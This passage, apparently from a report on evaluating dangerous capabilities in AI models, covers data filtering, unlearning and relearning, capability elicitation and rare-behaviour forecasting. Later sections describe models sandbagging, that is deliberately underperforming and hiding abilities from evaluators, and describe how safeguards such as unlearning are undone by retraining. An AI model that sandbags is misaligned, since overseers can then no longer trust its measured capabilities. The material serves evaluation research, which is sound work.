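These experiments show that a model may still have a fact after every statement of it is deleted from the training data. They provide much less evidence about how often a model would reconstruct something dangerous. Each coded city came with thousands of consistent examples, and the answer was a single word already familiar from the model's earlier training. Dangerous knowledge usually involves many steps and quantities, and the relevant documents are mixed with far more irrelevant ones. Treutlein and colleagues judged the models of 2024 unlikely to show this ability in safety-relevant settings.

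The number of facts a model must infer greatly affects its chance of completing a task. If a task depends on ten hidden facts and a model infers each one correctly 56% of the time, independently, it gets all ten about 0.3% of the time. At 95% per fact, it gets all ten about 60% of the time. Moderate improvements in single inferences can turn a negligible ability into a serious one, which is a reason to distrust a reassuring result from an older model.

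However, the experiments may understate what a model can infer, because they banned the written reasoning that ordinary use allows, and because varied pretraining data may supply hints that a narrow fine-tuning set lacks. If Wang and colleagues are right, deletion is least secure when the missing fact connects things the model already represents well, and more secure when the answer would be something new, such as an unpublished procedure. Even then, a model may work out parts of the procedure in writing from general principles, and none of these experiments measures how well it can do so.

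### Why silence is weak evidence of ignorance

A missing answer is hard to interpret even when a tester questions the model directly and it doesn't refuse. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, 20 independent attempts will all fail 36% of the time. A thousand failures are better evidence because they make any rate above about 0.3% implausible, but only for the wording and settings the tester used. Models that learned a fact in one direction ("A is B") have also often failed to answer the question in the other ("What is B?"), so a tester can miss a fact the model has learned by asking about it in the other direction.

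Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge models hold without expressing it. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and looked at every pair made up of one of each. Their measure is the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

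They computed K with two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either for producing an answer or for labeling a proposed answer true. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. If K is higher with the internal score than with any external one, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

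The test consisted of about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Internal K exceeded external K in every comparison, by an average of 40%, so an external score of 0.5 would correspond to an internal score of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

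For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had not produced it.

Knowledge that a model never expresses in its answers can still matter for safety. The models tested were better at judging proposed answers than at producing correct ones, though picking the right answer from a list is an easier task. It is unknown how large this gap is in frontier models, because the method took too much compute to try on larger models. Somebody with five candidate answers from the web could get help from a model that would never have volunteered the right one. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples from one prompt may also appear after a different prompt or some fine-tuning.

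### Fluent answers that are false

One question in *Inside-Out* was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, but the probe ranked both correct versions of the answer above all the wrong ones. A tester who saw only the output would have seen a confident answer and no sign of a problem.

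Asking again doesn't expose such errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. A user who asked Gemma the question 20 times and took the most common reply would almost certainly get "BMW". Across the three models, taking the most common of 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.0%.

Out-of-context reasoning seems to produce some false answers as well as the impressive inferences, as Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* from experiments on five models. A model learns to associate things that occur together, whether or not one follows from the other. Suppose the fine-tuning data mention several people who live in Paris, speak French and play chess. If the model is then told about a new person in Paris, it may conclude that she speaks French, which is reasonable, and that she plays chess, which is not, with nothing in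 the style of the two answers to distinguish them.

An evaluator who mistakes fluency for knowledge will overrate the model. If a model is right about 30% of the facts a task needs and makes up the rest just as fluently, a plan that depends on five of those facts will have all five right about 0.2% of the time, assuming independent errors. The plan may still look complete, and a novice who trusts it could end up worse off than with a textbook. Graders therefore need expertise or reference answers to tell true claims from false ones.

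If a reliable document in the training data contains the model's answer, the model probably recalled it. If no document does, the answer may be a sound inference or an invention. The training data can't show which, so the evaluator has to check the answer against outside evidence.

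## Comparing models trained with and without the dangerous material

The most direct way to find out what a set of documents taught a model is to train a second model, called a filtered model, without them. The developer keeps everything else the same, including model size, the amount of text and the training procedure. Suppose the ordinary model correctly answers 70% of questions on the subject of those documents and the filtered model 40%. The withheld documents then account for about 30 percentage points. The filtered model's 40% comes from guesses, documents the filter missed, and what the model inferred from hints elsewhere in its training data.

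Withholding a whole subject is meant to remove every copy of a fact, unlike the single-document comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. The estimate therefore depends on how good the filter is. If the filter misses documents, the measured difference between the models is too small, because the filtered model has still learned part of the subject. Deleting harmless documents makes the difference too large. For example, if the filter deletes a genetics textbook because of one chapter, the model does worse on the dangerous subject partly because it has learned less genetics.

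Training a frontier model twice, with and without the material, would be extremely expensive, so researchers use small models, which learn little about a difficult subject even when no documents are removed. A small difference between two weak models doesn't show that a strong model would learn equally little from the same text.

### Withholding biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance*. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, while other open experiments of this kind had used models with fewer than 2 billion. The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote its questions to cover biology that is closely related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

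The filter had two stages. The first used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 research papers on the stand-in subject. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier predicted from the text whether it belonged to the subject. Searching for words takes little computing power, and the classifier had to process only the 8% of documents that the blocklist flagged. Building and running the whole filter on more than 400 million documents took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

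The "strong" filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last tenth it kept flagged documents that the classifier rated as harmless. In a test collection, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. That 44% share was probably lower on the open web, where such documents are rarer. Another version deleted only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be on the subject, and it removed 0.9% of the main training documents instead of 8.4%. Most of what the strong filter deleted was therefore probably harmless, which could exaggerate the measured effect.

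Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Random guessing would score 25% on both versions of the stand-in test.

| Model | Stand-in test, multiple choice | Stand-in test, answers scored separately | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

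How much the filtered models still seemed to know depended on the version of the test. With multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the model with the strong filter scored 10 points above. In the other version, the researchers never showed the model the four options together. They computed the probability it gave each answer separately and took the most probable one as its choice. The same filtered model did no better than chance on this version.

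The second version is probably more accurate, because multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers. In the original WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. They also trained filtered models on papers that another model had rewritten with false biology. This should not have taught the models correct facts, yet their scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

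Another possible explanation for the drop was that filtering had removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered models less used to the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model further on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed almost the same.

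Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering makes models more knowledgeable. The weakly filtered model also scored 1.4 points higher than the strongly filtered one on the multiple-choice test, but with 868 questions that difference is well within sampling error.

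### Relearning as a measure of distance

Two models can both score at chance even though one needs an hour of extra training to match an unfiltered model and the other needs a month. To tell them apart, researchers train each model further on the withheld subject and record how much text it needs:

R = the fewest tokens of further training on the subject after which the model does as well as the unfiltered one

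R measures how far a model is from having a capability. It matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models resisted further training on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the stand-in subject, over 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training text.

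Any measured value of R is an upper limit on the true value, because someone more skilled might succeed with less text. R also depends on the test that defines "as well as". If the test is easy to game, as multiple choice is, a model can seem to have relearned a subject when it has only learned to exploit the questions.

### Withholding words instead of documents

Models can learn about a subject from brief mentions in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this example as a reason to filter individual words. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material and tried to remove it without affecting what the model learned about the neighbouring subject of biology. One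 version left the medical words visible but did not train the model to predict them, while the other replaced them with a blank marker.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. To make the results easier to interpret, they converted the loss on medical text into computing power:

slowdown = (computing power spent on the filtered model) / (computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss)

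For the largest models, replacing medical words with a marker produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the model had used over 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30. The 7,000 figure calls for some caution because Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning a factor of roughly 100 in computing power, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and that result doesn't depend on this calculation.

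The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers who want to use the method on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through the filter. When they deliberately mislabelled some words, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter setting can make up for a poor classifier, but it deletes more harmless text.

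*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a way to cope with missed documents. The researchers kept all the documents in the training data but reserved a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as covering that subject could change only the reserved weights, which they set to zero after training. Unlabelled documents could change any weights, but those on the unwanted subject still mostly changed the reserved ones, apparently because the model already relied on that part for the subject.

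The researchers used two stand-ins for dangerous material: Spanish, in a collection of children's stories in two languages, and biology, in Wikipedia. In one Spanish test, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the researchers removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By that measure, the remaining weights had learned the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabeled text.

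This method gives evaluators two models from a single training run, one with knowledge of the subject and one without it. The comparison is imperfect because the method also made the Wikipedia model slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computing power. The models were also very small, with at most 254 million parameters.

The Wikipedia experiment also shows how hard it is to decide where a subject ends. Deleting the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment along with the biology articles left the model knowing less biology than deleting the biology articles alone, but it also did more damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

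### Viral proteins

Some models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of on human language. These protein language models learn to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Several developers already withhold data about viruses from biological models whose weights they publish.

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested how well filtering training data works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They used performance on viral proteins in general as a stand-in for danger, but do not claim that it measures the ability to cause harm. Proteins are easier to filter than text because databases record which organism each protein comes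 from, while filtering text requires judging what each document is about.

The filtered models improved much less on viral proteins as they grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the decline that filtering caused in predicting viral sequences, so the average can fall even when filtering has almost no effect on some families.

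Further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The cost of this training rose with the size of the model, but was less than $80 in computing time even for the largest. Larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had left them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

They also found that part of the loss was not specific to viral data. When they trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. A filtered model can therefore improve on the withheld subject by improving at the general task.

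Computing power is equally cheap for text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, assuming that somebody already has suitable documents. Those are harder to get than the relevant protein sequences, most of which are public. The WMDP tests and their collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. Someone who had assembled one would also need the model less, although a novice might still want help understanding the documents.

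### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Unlearning methods take a model trained on everything and try to remove one subject by training it further. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal state towards random values when it processes text on that subject, and tries to leave it unchanged for other text. Afterwards, the model does badly on the subject, often worse than a filtered model.

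A bad score can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped using it. Relearning tests help distinguish these cases. If the knowledge is gone, the model should need about as much text to learn it as a model that never had it. If it needs far less, much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with something like unlearning during pretraining, again using medicine as the stand-in for dangerous material. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in reverse on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table compares three of these studies by how much text models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

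| Stand-in subject | Largest model | After filtering documents | After unlearning with RMU | After another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology in Wikipedia | 254 million parameters | 85–92 million tokens | 13 million tokens | 92 million tokens (removing reserved weights) |
| Medicine (word filtering) | 1.8 billion parameters | 1.5 times the RMU amount | Reference amount | 13 times the RMU amount (replacing medical words) |
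| Medicine (reverse steps) | 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens (RMU on a filtered model) | 2.09 million tokens (filtering plus reverse steps) |

In the first two studies, the unlearned models needed less text to catch up than any of the others. In Rathi and Radford's study, the unlearned model started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered ones, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began. An evaluator who compared only the starting scores would have concluded that it had the least medical knowledge, although it was the closest to regaining that knowledge.

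*Deep Ignorance* contains an even clearer test. The researchers took models that had undergone circuit breaking, which also scrambles a model's internal state on unwanted subjects, and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text. These models quickly began answering questions about the stand-in subject correctly again. The filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia text teaches almost nothing about that subject, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge throughout.

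Unlearning looks slightly better in the third row because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that was already filtered and so had little medical knowledge to hide. Their own method did far better. With it, a model of about 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. The advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with each larger size they tried.

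This result also shows that R doesn't measure only missing knowledge, so a model that needs 20 times as much text doesn't necessarily have a twentieth of the knowledge. The filtered model had never trained on the removed documents either, yet it needed a twentieth as much text to catch up. The reverse steps may have erased some medical knowledge that the filtered model had picked up from the remaining documents. They may also have made the model harder to train.

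2.09 million tokens is still very little, roughly 1.5 million words or 0.01% of the model's training text. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this and say they aim to make relearning harder. The result also depends on the measure. They counted the tokens needed for the model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. On medical questions, their model's advantage over a word-filtered model had disappeared by the end of a longer retraining run.

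Values of R from different studies are hardly comparable. After plain document filtering, restoring the models took about 0.1 million tokens in one study and 85 million or more in another, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 305 million. The studies used different models, texts and target scores. They also put different amounts of effort into restoring the models. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, searched for the training settings that restored each model with the least text. A large R may therefore mean only that researchers did not search hard for a way to restore the model with less text.

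### When the missing document is in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from a model's weights, but the model can still use a text that somebody gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered and unfiltered models all did well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract, but none of the safeguards withstood the combination of abstracts and further training.

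A company that hosts its own model could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for users it trusts. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot control what people put in the prompt.

Comparing filtered and unfiltered models measures what they know from training, and the result may not hold for a model with web search. If the missing fact is on a public page, the filtered model can look it up, and the difference between the two models may largely disappear. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the user could have run the same search. But a novice may not know what to search for or may not understand the paper they find, and a filtered model may still be able to help with both.

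## Finding the best performance a model can be brought to

A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester works to raise it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment that raised models' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to 20-fold by letting them use tools and write out their reasoning, among other techniques. A tester who skipped those steps would have greatly underestimated what an attacker could have done with the models.

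### From plain questions to fine-tuning

Evaluators can sensibly start with the techniques that need the fewest resources and work up to those that need the most. They begin with a helpful-only model, so that refusals don't lower the score. They then improve the prompts by stating the task clearly, including worked examples and trying different wordings. Even small differences in a prompt can affect the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Next, evaluators let the model reason at greater length and attempt each question many times. They then add tools, such as web search or a program for running code, and finally fine-tune the model on examples of the task.

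Recording the score after each step shows who could obtain the gain. Suppose the steps together raise a model's score from 10% to 60%. If most of the gain came from better prompts, anyone with an account could get it, though many users would get less because they don't know what to ask. If most of it came from fine-tuning, only people who have the weights or the company's permission to fine-tune the model could get it.

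The gain from a technique also depends on which techniques were applied before it. Web search might add 15 points to an ordinary model's score but only 2 to a fine-tuned model's, if the fine-tuning covered the same facts a search would have found. An evaluator who added search last would underestimate how much it can help. Evaluators can find out which techniques the final score depends on by removing one at a time from the full set and retesting.

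### How much effort is enough

DeepMind's paper defines elicitation as finding the score a model could probably reach with an amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computing "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". An evaluator worried about a lone graduate can therefore stop much sooner than one worried about a government laboratory.

The paper states that this gives no clear stopping point, because there is always some way to improve a model's performance. A developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, in both hours and quality of work, but the paper describes this as probably too cautious and a poor use of time. It doesn't specify how much effort is appropriate.

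Searching for a model's best performance may be less wasteful than the paper suggests. A developer has one team and a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the model remains available and can learn from each other. Once somebody publishes a better technique, even an unskilled attacker can copy it.

A workable rule would be to decide how large a budget to assume for the attacker before testing, spend at least that much, and stop only when several quite different techniques have produced no measurable gain. The smallest gain that can be measured depends on the size of the test. On 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a gain of 3 points may be chance.

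Developers rarely publish the budget they assume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to extrapolate from its own elicitation resources to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave that company 75% on this criterion and asked what resources it thought attackers had and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether the company kept its promise.

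The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further than most company policies (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but the European Commission lets providers of the most advanced models rely on it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to limit the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and they must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in normal use.

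These requirements set a higher standard than DeepMind's definition. Even if a company's threat model describes a novice, matching a novice's effort isn't enough, because the code separately requires state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice. Under the code, companies should also give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough time, staff and computing power. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Part of the engineering budget is for finding software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

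The code doesn't specify how capable the people who might misuse a model are. Its glossary does define one kind of outside attacker that companies must protect their systems from, roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of misusers would make the duty to match them much easier to check. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with what eight developers have reported. The measures it lists include results over five attempts and flexible limits on the length of a model's output.

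### OpenAI's test of a worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough published attempts to find a model's upper limit. OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how frequently the models refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what somebody could do with them after further training. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity through further training. They did not release the resulting models.

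They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the fine-tuned model with three open models from other companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards.

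| What they tried | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model not to refuse | Large gain on a test where the released model scored 0% because it refused | No gain, because the model had not refused |
| Web browsing | A large part of the overall gain | The model didn't browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4% |
| Training on the subject | Some gain, but still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
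| Repeated attempts | No gain from taking the most common answer | An estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level challenges |

The test in the first row required long answers about biological threats. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher.

On OpenAI's other biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. On four external tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on simulated attacks on a computer network unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures there to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which extra training on security puzzles did little to fix.

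OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released it.

The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion fairly well, because Wallace and colleagues compared a specially trained model with one that had received no such training. It still depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. The comparison with other companies' models is weaker because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so the lead they report for gpt-oss is probably too large. This error makes a judgement about marginal risk more cautious, since it makes the release look more significant than it was.

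They also say they may not have found the limit. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out in pretraining. Relearning such material can take little training for someone who has the documents. The study is good evidence of what a capable team could get from this model in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out that another team would get more.

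### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability. When the model stops refusing, its answers show what it already knew. The increase in ability is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new.

The same difficulty arises with prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French. Asking the model to answer like a professional translator fairly tests whether it can translate, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt does not, because the prompt then supplies the ability.

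Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a general test based on a model's "accessible support", the behaviours it can produce in practice within a stated budget. Training that makes these behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and training that adds new ones is creation. The definition specifies "in practice" because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so it could produce nearly anything in theory.

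| Before the training | How an evaluator could find out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually succeeds | Ask a few times | Elicitation |
| It succeeds rarely | Ask thousands of times and look for any success | Elicitation |
| It would have to get through a long series of unlikely steps | Whole attempts fail, but the model succeeds with search, tools or checks along the way | On the border, towards creation |
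| It has no way to get there | It fails until somebody supplies new information or changes how it learns | Creation |

The size of the improvement doesn't settle which row applies. Developers often train models by rewarding good answers while penalising them for moving too far from their original behaviour. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best result of this training is

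q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Suppose a model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the success rate to about 13% with β = 0.2, and to about 96% with β = 0.1. The training only makes an existing answer more frequent, though an observer might think the model had suddenly acquired a new skill.

The distinction is less clear for tasks with many steps. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who samples it 1,000 times will probably see a success, so further training counts as elicitation. With 30 such steps, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts, so nobody would see a success and the same training would look like creation.

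But if the user can tell whether each step worked and retry it if it didn't, the ten-step task takes 20 single-step tries on average and the 30-step task takes 60. The longer task thus becomes easy without any change to the model. Li and Liu accept that what counts as accessible depends on the budget and the method of generating answers, so their test gives a definite result only after an evaluator has specified both.

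For deciding whether a model is dangerous, the attacker's skills and resources matter more than whether training brought out an existing ability or created a new one. If the assumed attacker could carry out the training, the evaluator should count the resulting ability either way. The distinction matters more for deciding how much the model adds, because if the training examples supplied the ability, whoever assembled them could probably have taught it to another model.

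An evaluator can test this by fine-tuning an older or filtered model on the same examples. If that model reaches the newer model's level, most of the ability probably came from the examples. If it remains far behind, the newer model's ability also depended on something the examples didn't supply, such as background knowledge or a greater capacity to learn.

### Testing the methods on models with hidden abilities

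When fine-tuning fails to improve a model, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the method was poor. Researchers therefore test their methods on models in which they have hidden an ability themselves.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required several hundred examples. Training on one type of problem also restored performance on other types.

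The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, it performed worse than it did with the password, however many examples the researchers used. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, rewarding good answers still recovered most of the hidden ability, as long as the examples weren't too poor. This suggests that fine-tuning is least reliable where the model's knowledge exceeds the testers', because they can't write good examples.

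A model may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, because somebody trained it to or because it developed the tendency itself. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this with locked models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and another team had to identify the locked ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly after 160 person-hours in which it was not allowed to train the models. It classified two correctly after 80 more hours with training allowed.

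The training was more useful than that result suggests. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every locked model. But training sometimes improved the unlocked models too, so the team could not treat improvement as proof that a model was locked. Ordinary evaluators face the same ambiguity whenever a score rises after fine-tuning.

Training a model on examples from tasks where it had not underperformed did not restore the hidden ability, unlike in the earlier experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues. This is a problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because evaluators often have to train on harmless proxy tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

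*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) reports a method that alters a model's internal state. On eleven locked models, it recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the change passed a threshold, and then the ability suddenly reappeared. An evaluator who tried a weaker change and saw no progress would have concluded that the model had no hidden ability, which is a good reason not to stop after one technique fails.

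Researchers are also trying to make password locks harder to break. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model trained to change its internal state as well as its answers when the password is missing. Methods that work on simple locks need to work on models like this one too before anyone relies on them to show that a model lacks an ability.

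### Rare answers

A model that seldom gives the right answer can still be useful to someone who asks often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one answer in 1,000 is right, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer, and 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance.

The user also has to recognise a right answer. Suppose the user accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Among 1,000 answers with one right answer on average, the user would accept about 50 wrong answers and 0.9 right ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted answers would be right. For half of them to be right, the user could accept only about one in 1,100 wrong answers, and a novice who could judge that accurately would have little need for the model.

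Repetition therefore helps most when checking an answer takes little time and few materials. A computer can test a piece of code thousands of times, but a laboratory procedure may take weeks and use up materials. Gekhman and colleagues found that taking the most common answer hardly helps. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts could be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for weaknesses. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to remain unnoticed on a live system.

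An average success rate can also mislead, because two models that both score 1% on a single attempt can perform very differently over 100 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly will get about 63% of the questions right at least once, while a model that always answers the same 1% of questions correctly and never gets the rest will still solve only 1%. Evaluators need to record results for each question separately to tell these models apart.

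### Forecasting from small tests

A developer may test a few thousand requests before release, while users may send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave across many more requests than they had tested. They measured the probability that a request would produce a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did. They could usually calculate this from the probabilities the model gave to each word of a specified answer, without waiting for the model to produce it.

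A few requests often have much higher probabilities than the rest, and a larger sample is likely to include more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest probability one would expect among n requests. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. They estimated these from the ten highest values in the test. The invented example below shows how the method works. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log Q by the same amount, here 1.5.

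| Number of requests | Highest expected probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast suggests that someone who tried 100,000 different requests would find one that produces a harmful answer about once every 60 times the model answers it. A developer who looked only at the measured values might think the model was safe.

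Even if no single request is likely to succeed, the total risk can be high. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n requests, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of getting at least one is about 63%. A single determined attacker can keep repeating the request most likely to produce one, while the total risk across all requests matters more when many people each ask once.

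Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve were too low in 72%.

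A factor of ten is a large error for a safety decision. If the forecast success rate is one in 10,000 attempts and the true rate is one in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of about 10%. The forecasts are therefore better for showing that a model needs more testing than for showing that it is safe.

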